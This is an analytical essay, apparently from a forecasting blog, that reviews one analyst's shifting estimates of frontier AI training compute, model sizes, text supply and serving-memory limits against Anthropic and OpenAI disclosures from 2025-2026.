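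The best size for a model grows with the square root of its training compute, so a fourfold cut in compute should halve Opus from 650 to 325 billion active parameters. Nesov thought serving a model that small would cost less than Anthropic's margin implied. SemiAnalysis had put Anthropic's gross margin on Opus 4.8, the share of revenue left after paying for the compute, at over 80%. Nesov's 650-billion-parameter model matched that if the chips serving it ran at 60-70% efficiency. A model half the size would match it if the chips ran at only about 30%.

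He settled on a compromise of about 40% efficiency and 60 training tokens per parameter. For fixed compute, halving the tokens per parameter multiplies the parameter count by √2, so 325 billion parameters become about 460 billion.

The evidence doesn't require this compromise. Nesov treats SemiAnalysis's margins as lower bounds, and a model with 325 billion active parameters and a margin of nearly 90% would also be consistent with them. He also chose the ratio of 60 to make the other numbers fit, and no measurement supports it.

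Even 8e25 may be too high. McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's totals include reinforcement learning, so a model with 8e25 of pretraining could have used at most 2e25 on later training without exceeding 1e26. If Opus 4.x was among the models that used "considerably less" than 1e26, its pretraining must have been smaller than Nesov now thinks.

### The largest models of 2026 and the next run

Nesov's estimates for the largest models have fallen much further. To make the estimates comparable, the last column of this table shows how much compute the same chips would deliver in the same time in BF16.

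| Date of estimate | Model | Estimate | In BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Largest models of 2026 | 5e27, BF16 | 5e27 |
| May 2025 | Largest models of 2026 | 4e27, BF16 | 4e27 |
| Mid-2026 | Largest models of 2026, "probably Mythos 5" | 1.3e27, FP8 | 6.5e26 |
| December 2026 | Fable 5.0 | 3e26, BF16 (conditional) | 3e26 |
| Mid-2026 | Next larger run | 6e27, FP8 | 3e27 |
| December 2026 | Next larger run | 1.5e27, BF16 | 1.5e27 |

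The first two estimates assumed a gigawatt-scale training system. Nesov expected companies to build such systems in 2025 and release models trained on them in 2026, but Abilene had only two of its eight buildings running at the end of 2025. By mid-2026 he had lowered his assumption about the hardware to 300 MW, which explains most of the drop to 1.3e27. The latest drop, like the one for Opus, comes half from a change of format and half from a reduction in the assumed hardware.

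Nesov offered 3e26 FLOP for Fable only as a supposition, in a discussion of whether governments could agree to limit dangerous AI by monitoring large groups of chips. A commenter, backslashN, feared that such agreements would fail if frontier models need less than 1e26 FLOP, because a hidden project could train one. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities take. If Fable 5.0 needed 3e26 FLOP, and methods that became available later in 2026 could match it with a third of the compute, an equally good model would still need 1e26 FLOP, or about 32,000 H100s for three months. Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, still concluded that covert projects are easier than supporters of such agreements had assumed.

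If Nesov's new guess for Opus is wrong, his guess for Fable is probably wrong by a similar factor, because the two aren't independent. In mid-2026 he estimated that Mythos took about four times the compute of Opus 4.x, and his new numbers keep that ratio. The ratio is consistent with prices, since Anthropic charges twice as much for Mythos 5 as for Opus 4.8, and a model with twice the active parameters would take four times the compute to train. But prices also reflect demand, so they are poor evidence about size.

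Kaplan's loss data fit part of Nesov's account. Mythos Preview, from April, and Fable 5, from June, both have a loss of 0.250, as they would if they came from the same pretraining run. Fable 5.2 reached 0.237. Nesov guesses that Anthropic continued training Fable 5 on more text, in which case Fable 5.2 used more compute than Fable 5. He thinks Opus 5.5, at 0.243, is a new model that benefits from the better methods.

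Anthropic also has three unreleased models, the best of which reached 0.225 in November. Nesov suspects that even this one is a new model of about Fable's size. He expects the next larger model to come from Anthropic's next frontier pretraining run. On November 30 Amodei announced that this run would be delayed by at least six weeks to allow time for security and alignment work, and Nesov puts its start in January 2027. His 1.5e27 figure is a forecast for that run, and nobody can check it until Anthropic discloses more.

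### The share of compute that goes to pretraining

These smaller totals cast doubt on Nesov's mid-2026 figures for the share of a company's power used for pretraining, which were 15-30% for 2026 models and 25-33% for 2027 models.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the week of July 13-20, safety work used about 6% of the company's research and development compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure isolates pretraining, and both are shares of research and development compute alone, whereas Nesov's are shares of all the compute a company controls.

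His revised numbers are more useful here. At 40% utilization, a three-month run of 3e26 in BF16 takes about 95,000 H100s, which draw around 140 MW. Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, by OpenAI's account, so pretraining Fable 5.0 would have used 10% of its capacity. Nesov's 300 MW would have been 21%. By the same method, a 1.5e27 run needs slightly under 0.5 GW of Blackwell chips, or 12-16% of the 3-4 GW he expected a company to have at the end of 2026. These shares could be higher if Anthropic's utilization is below 40%. At Behemoth's 20%, they would double to about what he first assumed.

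Final training runs look even smaller as a share of compute spending. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At $2 per H100-hour, a 1e26 run costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending, and a 3e26 run about 4%.

Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 1e26. If he is right, the size of the largest training system, which Nesov has tracked more closely than anything else, is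 a poor guide to which company will have the best model. Nesov's forecast of a run fifteen times larger than 1e26 suggests he doesn't expect Anthropic to try to stay at the frontier with smaller runs.

### Running out of text

A larger training run also needs more text, and Nesov has repeatedly tried to predict when developers will run short. By the rule that compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, a run that uses C FLOP and r tokens per active parameter needs √(C × r / 6) tokens. Quadrupling either C or r therefore doubles the text needed.

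The best value of r is uncertain. A 2022 study, Chinchilla, found about 20 tokens per parameter at 6e23 FLOP, and Meta found 40 for Llama 3 at 4e25. Both results are for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A January 2025 paper showed that mixture-of-experts models need about three times as many tokens per active parameter as dense models if one parameter in eight is active, and six times as many if one in 32 is. Nesov multiplied Meta's 40 by these factors to get 120 and 240.

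| Date | Tokens per active parameter | Supply of data | When Nesov expected a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 60 (dense model) | 50 trillion tokens, used 5 to 15 times | Between 6e27 and 5e28 FLOP |
| May 2025 | 120 to 240 | About 40 trillion tokens, used 5 times | Mild in 2026, severe by 2028-2029 |
| Mid-2026 | 120, later 240 | 200 trillion different tokens | From 2027 |

In 2025, Nesov moved the date earlier because of the paper on mixture-of-experts models. A 4e27 run would need 280 to 400 trillion tokens, and the whole of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had about 240 trillion before 2023, most of poor quality. In 2026, he moved the date later again because he had cut his compute estimate for that year's models and raised his estimate of the available data, perhaps half of which is text. A 1.3e27 run needs 160 trillion tokens, less than the 200 trillion he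 estimated were available. The 6e27 run he expected next would have needed 350 trillion.

His December 2026 revision postpones the shortage again, mainly because the run is smaller. A run of 1.5e27 needs about 120 trillion tokens at 60 tokens per parameter, and even at 120 tokens per parameter it would need about 170 trillion, within the supply of 200 trillion. The lower ratio matters more for the next generation, because it doubles the compute at which the supply runs out, from 2e27 to 4e27. If compute then grows by the factor of 3.3 that Nesov had tentatively assumed between his 2027 and 2028 models, the 2028 model would take 5e27 and be the first to run short.

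The ratio of 60 is doubtful, however. It is three times the 20 tokens per parameter that Chinchilla found at a far smaller scale, with the factor of three adjusting for a model that has one parameter in eight active. Meta later measured twice Chinchilla's figure. A reader of the mid-2026 post had also argued for a correction in the opposite direction, citing Farseer, a newer scaling law in which the best ratio keeps rising with compute. Nesov replied that Farseer's experiments went only up to 3e21 FLOP and that he expected the ratio to stay fairly stable.

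If Nesov's new figures are right, Anthropic has not yet trained a Claude model large enough to test the prediction. On those figures, Opus 4.x would have needed 27 trillion tokens, fewer than the 36 trillion that the Chinese developer Alibaba used for its Qwen 3 models.

Developers can also use the same text more than once. A 2023 paper found that training on a dataset five times is almost as good as having five times as much text, and that up to 15 passes still help somewhat. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* doubted that this would hold for today's datasets, because the paper's datasets had fewer than a trillion tokens. A very large dataset already covers the same content many times, so further passes might add less than the paper implies. For example, twenty explanations of Schrödinger's equation may teach a model little more about it than ten do.

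Nesov answered that ordinary scaling laws already account for diminishing returns from more text, and that new text can be worse than old. In the same paper, models did better when the researchers kept only the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia and used it twice. A developer could therefore repeat its best text many times and use its worst text once or never. In his mid-2026 estimates, Nesov assumed that developers would make up half of any data shortage by repeating data and half by making the model larger than would otherwise be best. The 6e27 run needed 1.75 times as much data as was available, so he increased both the repetition and the model size by a factor of 1.32.

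## Model size and release dates

In early 2025, Nesov predicted that GPT-5 would come out late that year at the earliest. He assumed it would use 100 times GPT-4's training compute, or 2e27 FLOP, for which OpenAI would need about 200,000 Blackwell chips. If Nvidia delivered them early in the year, four months of pretraining and a month of further training would put the release in November. Once it was clear that a GPT-4.5 would come first, he moved his guess to about February 2026.

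That spring he changed the forecast again, because Bloomberg had reported a low chip count for Abilene. He now thought a model trained with 2e27 FLOPs probably wouldn't come out in 2025. Altman had promised GPT-5 within months, so OpenAI would have to give that name to a different model.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it took less training compute than even GPT-4.5. Nesov was right on both points, though partly by luck, since the Bloomberg count was far too low. The correct count leads to the same conclusion, because Abilene's first building wasn't fully running until late September.

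He was less sure about GPT-5's size. Shortly before the launch, he suggested it might be a reasoning model with 7 trillion parameters, 830 billion of them active. After trying it, he thought it could be as small as 1 trillion, with 250 billion active. He had been impressed by how capable OpenAI's small open model, gpt-oss-120b, was for its size. By his estimate, GPT-5's price was also compatible with 850 billion active parameters, so it didn't settle the question.

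Epoch AI and Nesov explain differently why OpenAI put its most anticipated name on a smaller model. Epoch AI points to the training that follows pretraining. Scaling it up takes a lot of experiments and high-quality data, and both are harder to manage with a large, new model. OpenAI was also short of time, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. Nesov thinks OpenAI lacked the hardware to run a larger model for all its users.

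### How memory limits model size

A model's parameters have to sit in the fast memory attached to the chips. This applies to mixture-of-experts models too, because each new token may need different parameters.

The relevant memory is that of a scale-up system, a group of chips joined by very fast links. A server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes (TB), a rack of 72 GB200 packages has 14 TB, and a group of 256 of Google's Ironwood chips has 50 TB. Nesov assumes that parameters fill half the memory and take up four bits (half a byte) each, so one terabyte of memory holds one trillion parameters. An H100 server can then hold a model with 0.64 trillion parameters, and a GB200 rack can hold one with 14 trillion.

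A company can split a larger model across several systems, which process each token in turn, but every extra system adds a delay. Chips generate text one step at a time, and at each step they must read the parameters from memory. Here is how Nesov finds the limit for GB200 racks:

1. He wants a user to receive up to 80 tokens per second. With a technique that produces about three tokens per step, each step can take 37.5 milliseconds.
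2. A GB200 chip needs 24 milliseconds to read all its memory, so reading the half that holds parameters takes 12.
3. The other half stores the conversations in progress. Each rack reads only the part belonging to the requests it is handling at that moment, so this adds 12 milliseconds in total, however many racks there are.
4. That leaves 25.5 milliseconds for parameters, enough for two racks.

Two racks have about 28 TB of memory (rounded up), so the largest model has about 27T parameters. The same calculation allows two H100 servers and a model of up to 1.3T parameters. These are upper limits because Nesov ignores network and computation delays.

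Nesov estimates that GPT-4.5 has about 7T parameters, which puts it above the limit, and OpenAI released it before the company had enough GB200 racks. At that size, it would have needed five of the best eight-chip servers then available and could have produced at most 44 tokens per second. He adds that if GPT-4.5 was faster than that, it was probably smaller than he thinks.

New hardware doesn't remove the limit immediately. Nvidia introduced the GB200 rack in 2024, but companies installed it at gigawatt scale only in 2026. Factories and construction crews can't produce everything at once, so the first racks arrive many months before most of the others. Nesov estimates that serving a flagship model to hundreds of millions of users takes high hundreds of megawatts or more, which requires most of the racks. He suggested that companies would use the first racks for reinforcement learning on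 a larger model, then serve that model widely once the rest arrived.

One commenter doubted that a model needs to fit in a few scale-up systems. The Chinese company DeepSeek serves its V3 model in units of 40 servers, each unit with 320 chips and 25.6 TB of memory. Nesov replied in mid-2026 that this method adds delay. DeepSeek spreads the parts of each layer over many servers, so a token crosses the slower network between servers about twice per layer. In Nesov's arrangement, a token crosses that network only when it moves from one scale-up system to the next. He doubted that DeepSeek's method would stay fast and cheap for the largest models, but he didn't rule it out.

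DeepSeek-V3 isn't a clear counterexample, because it has only 671 billion parameters and would fit in two H100 servers anyway. But if the method works for much larger models, OpenAI could have served one on its older servers in 2025, and memory wouldn't explain OpenAI's choice with GPT-5.

### The forecasts of late 2025

At the end of 2025, Nesov used the memory argument to predict which companies would have the largest flagship models. He thought Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 were the largest at the time, with several trillion parameters each, because Google and Amazon already had systems with 6 to 8 TB of memory. Nvidia's customers were about a year behind.

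| Claim | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI keeps a smaller flagship until mid to late 2026 | GPT-5.5, in spring 2026, came from a clearly better pretraining run | Right direction, a few months too late |
| xAI can serve Grok 5, with 6T parameters, from early 2026 | A GB200 rack has room for it | Plausible as a claim about hardware |
| Google and Anthropic have flagships (Gemini 4, Opus 5) with tens of trillions of parameters around the end of 2026 | Both names were in use by October 2026, but neither company has disclosed a size | Probably too high for Opus |
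| OpenAI then falls behind until 2028-2029 unless it gets Google's chips | Nesov's later limits for Nvidia's racks are well above his model sizes | Unlikely for the reason he gave |

Nesov qualified the first claim by saying that he expected OpenAI to release a larger model well before mid-2026, perhaps immediately, but to restrict it with high prices or usage limits. GPT-5.5 also fits his prediction that the first racks would be used for reinforcement learning. In March 2026 Altman said that OpenAI was training at Abilene, and SemiAnalysis later reported that this training was reinforcement learning. Nesov considers GPT-5.5 the first model of Opus's class that OpenAI put through that stage.

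The Grok 5 claim is about what xAI's hardware allowed. Nesov thought xAI would have an advantage over OpenAI because it had fewer users to serve and so needed fewer racks. A late release would show that xAI was slow to finish the model, not that it lacked the hardware.

Nesov expected Anthropic's next step up in size in late 2026 or early 2027, but Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. It was probably also smaller than he expected. His December 2026 guess of 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5.0, with 60 tokens per active parameter, implies about 0.9T active parameters. If one parameter in eight is active, the total is about 7T. A 20T model with the same proportions would need more than 2e27 FLOP.

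This conclusion depends heavily on sparsity, the ratio of total to active parameters. With one parameter in 30 active, and the higher token ratio that goes with it, the same 3e26 FLOP would suit a model with 19T total parameters. A reader of the mid-2026 post argued for higher sparsity, which is common in Chinese models. Nesov replied that Chinese developers choose it because they lack the compute for more active parameters and because their serving hardware limits them to about 1T total parameters. He argued that for a given total, a model with more active parameters is better. The reader found this fairly convincing but noted that nobody outside the companies knows how much data they have, which matters because sparser models need more data.

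### The mid-2026 revision

In *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov compared the largest model a company could serve each year with the one its training compute would justify.

| Year | Serving limit | Nesov's estimate of the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.1-1.3T | 4.2T, if memory allowed |
| 2025 | 27T | 7T |
| 2026 | 20T | 10T |
| 2027 | 83T | 30T |
| 2028 | 442T | 240T |
| 2029 | 1,700T | 650T |

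(The limit dips in 2026 because the GB300, an upgraded GB200, has more memory but takes longer to read it, so only one rack meets the speed target.)

In this table, memory limits model size only in 2024. The delay in installing new racks extends that limit into 2025 and early 2026, but after that training compute matters more. This change undermines the forecast that OpenAI would fall behind again. A 10T model fits in a single GB200 rack, and Nvidia's Rubin racks could serve the 30T model of 2027 with plenty of memory to spare. The December figures leave even more to spare, because a 1.5e27 FLOP run would produce a model of only about 16T.

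The predicted jump from 30T to 240T total parameters in 2028 surprised readers. Active parameters only double, from 3.8T to 7.9T. The rest of the increase comes from sparsity, since Nesov assumes companies will go from activating one parameter in eight to one in 30 once they have Nvidia's much larger Kyber racks, which hold 110 TB each. He estimates that the 240T model would cost users about $33 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for Mythos 5.

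A commenter said that SemiAnalysis now expected Kyber to be late and not to be ready in time for the Rubin Ultra chips that Nesov pairs it with. This wouldn't affect the 2027 model, but it could delay the 240T model, which is nearly three times the size that would fit on four ordinary Rubin racks.

### OpenAI's loss data

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted developers to use the measure in shared safety standards, but readers can also use it to check Nesov's guesses about which models share a base (the model after pretraining).

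Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities over every token in a text. OpenAI used text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. As Kaplan points out, reinforcement learning comes after pre-training and doesn't affect the result, so two products built on the same base model should have the same loss.

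Nesov guessed that GPT-4o's base probably became o3 and then GPT-5.1. The data are consistent with this. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The loss then stayed almost flat up to GPT-5.2.

Equal loss doesn't prove that two models share a base, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference between GPT-5.2 and the original GPT-4, which is certainly a different model. That comparison may also be unfair to the later models. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and if the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict. The test also used little text, and the researcher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole curve might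 be an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses, which fits Nesov's suggestion that they were about the same size and might even share a base model. He also suggested that GPT-5.5 might have taken 1.3e27 FLOP, about twice his figure for GPT-4.5. This now looks less likely, because twice the compute and a year of better methods should have given GPT-5.5 a noticeably lower loss.

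The larger step came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. By this fit, the loss fell more in the nine months from February to November 2026 than in the previous three years.

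The LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, the internal name for GPT-5.5, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more compute than its earlier models had used, so it could train several larger models in quick succession. The gap of five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 was long enough for a training run of three to four months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

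If gw is right, a memory shortage was a lesser cause of OpenAI's slow progress. The flat stretch before 2026 supports this. Memory limits a model's size, but a company can still train a better model of the same size. Over two years, OpenAI's methods and data should have improved enough to lower the loss. A memory shortage also can't easily explain the rapid gains after GPT-5.5, since OpenAI was still installing the same generation of racks.

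GPT-4.5 is the best evidence for Nesov's view. It gave OpenAI a base model about as good as GPT-5.5's in early 2025, yet OpenAI took more than a year to release a reasoning model of that quality. A pretraining failure doesn't explain why OpenAI left that base model unused. Nesov argues that reinforcement learning requires the model to generate enormous amounts of text, which would have been too slow on the older servers. But Epoch AI's account, that the later training of a large model takes too much experimentation, also explains the delay and doesn't require a shortage of server memory.

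Raschka would like to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would show how much of the 2026 improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods, but OpenAI has not published the compute figures.
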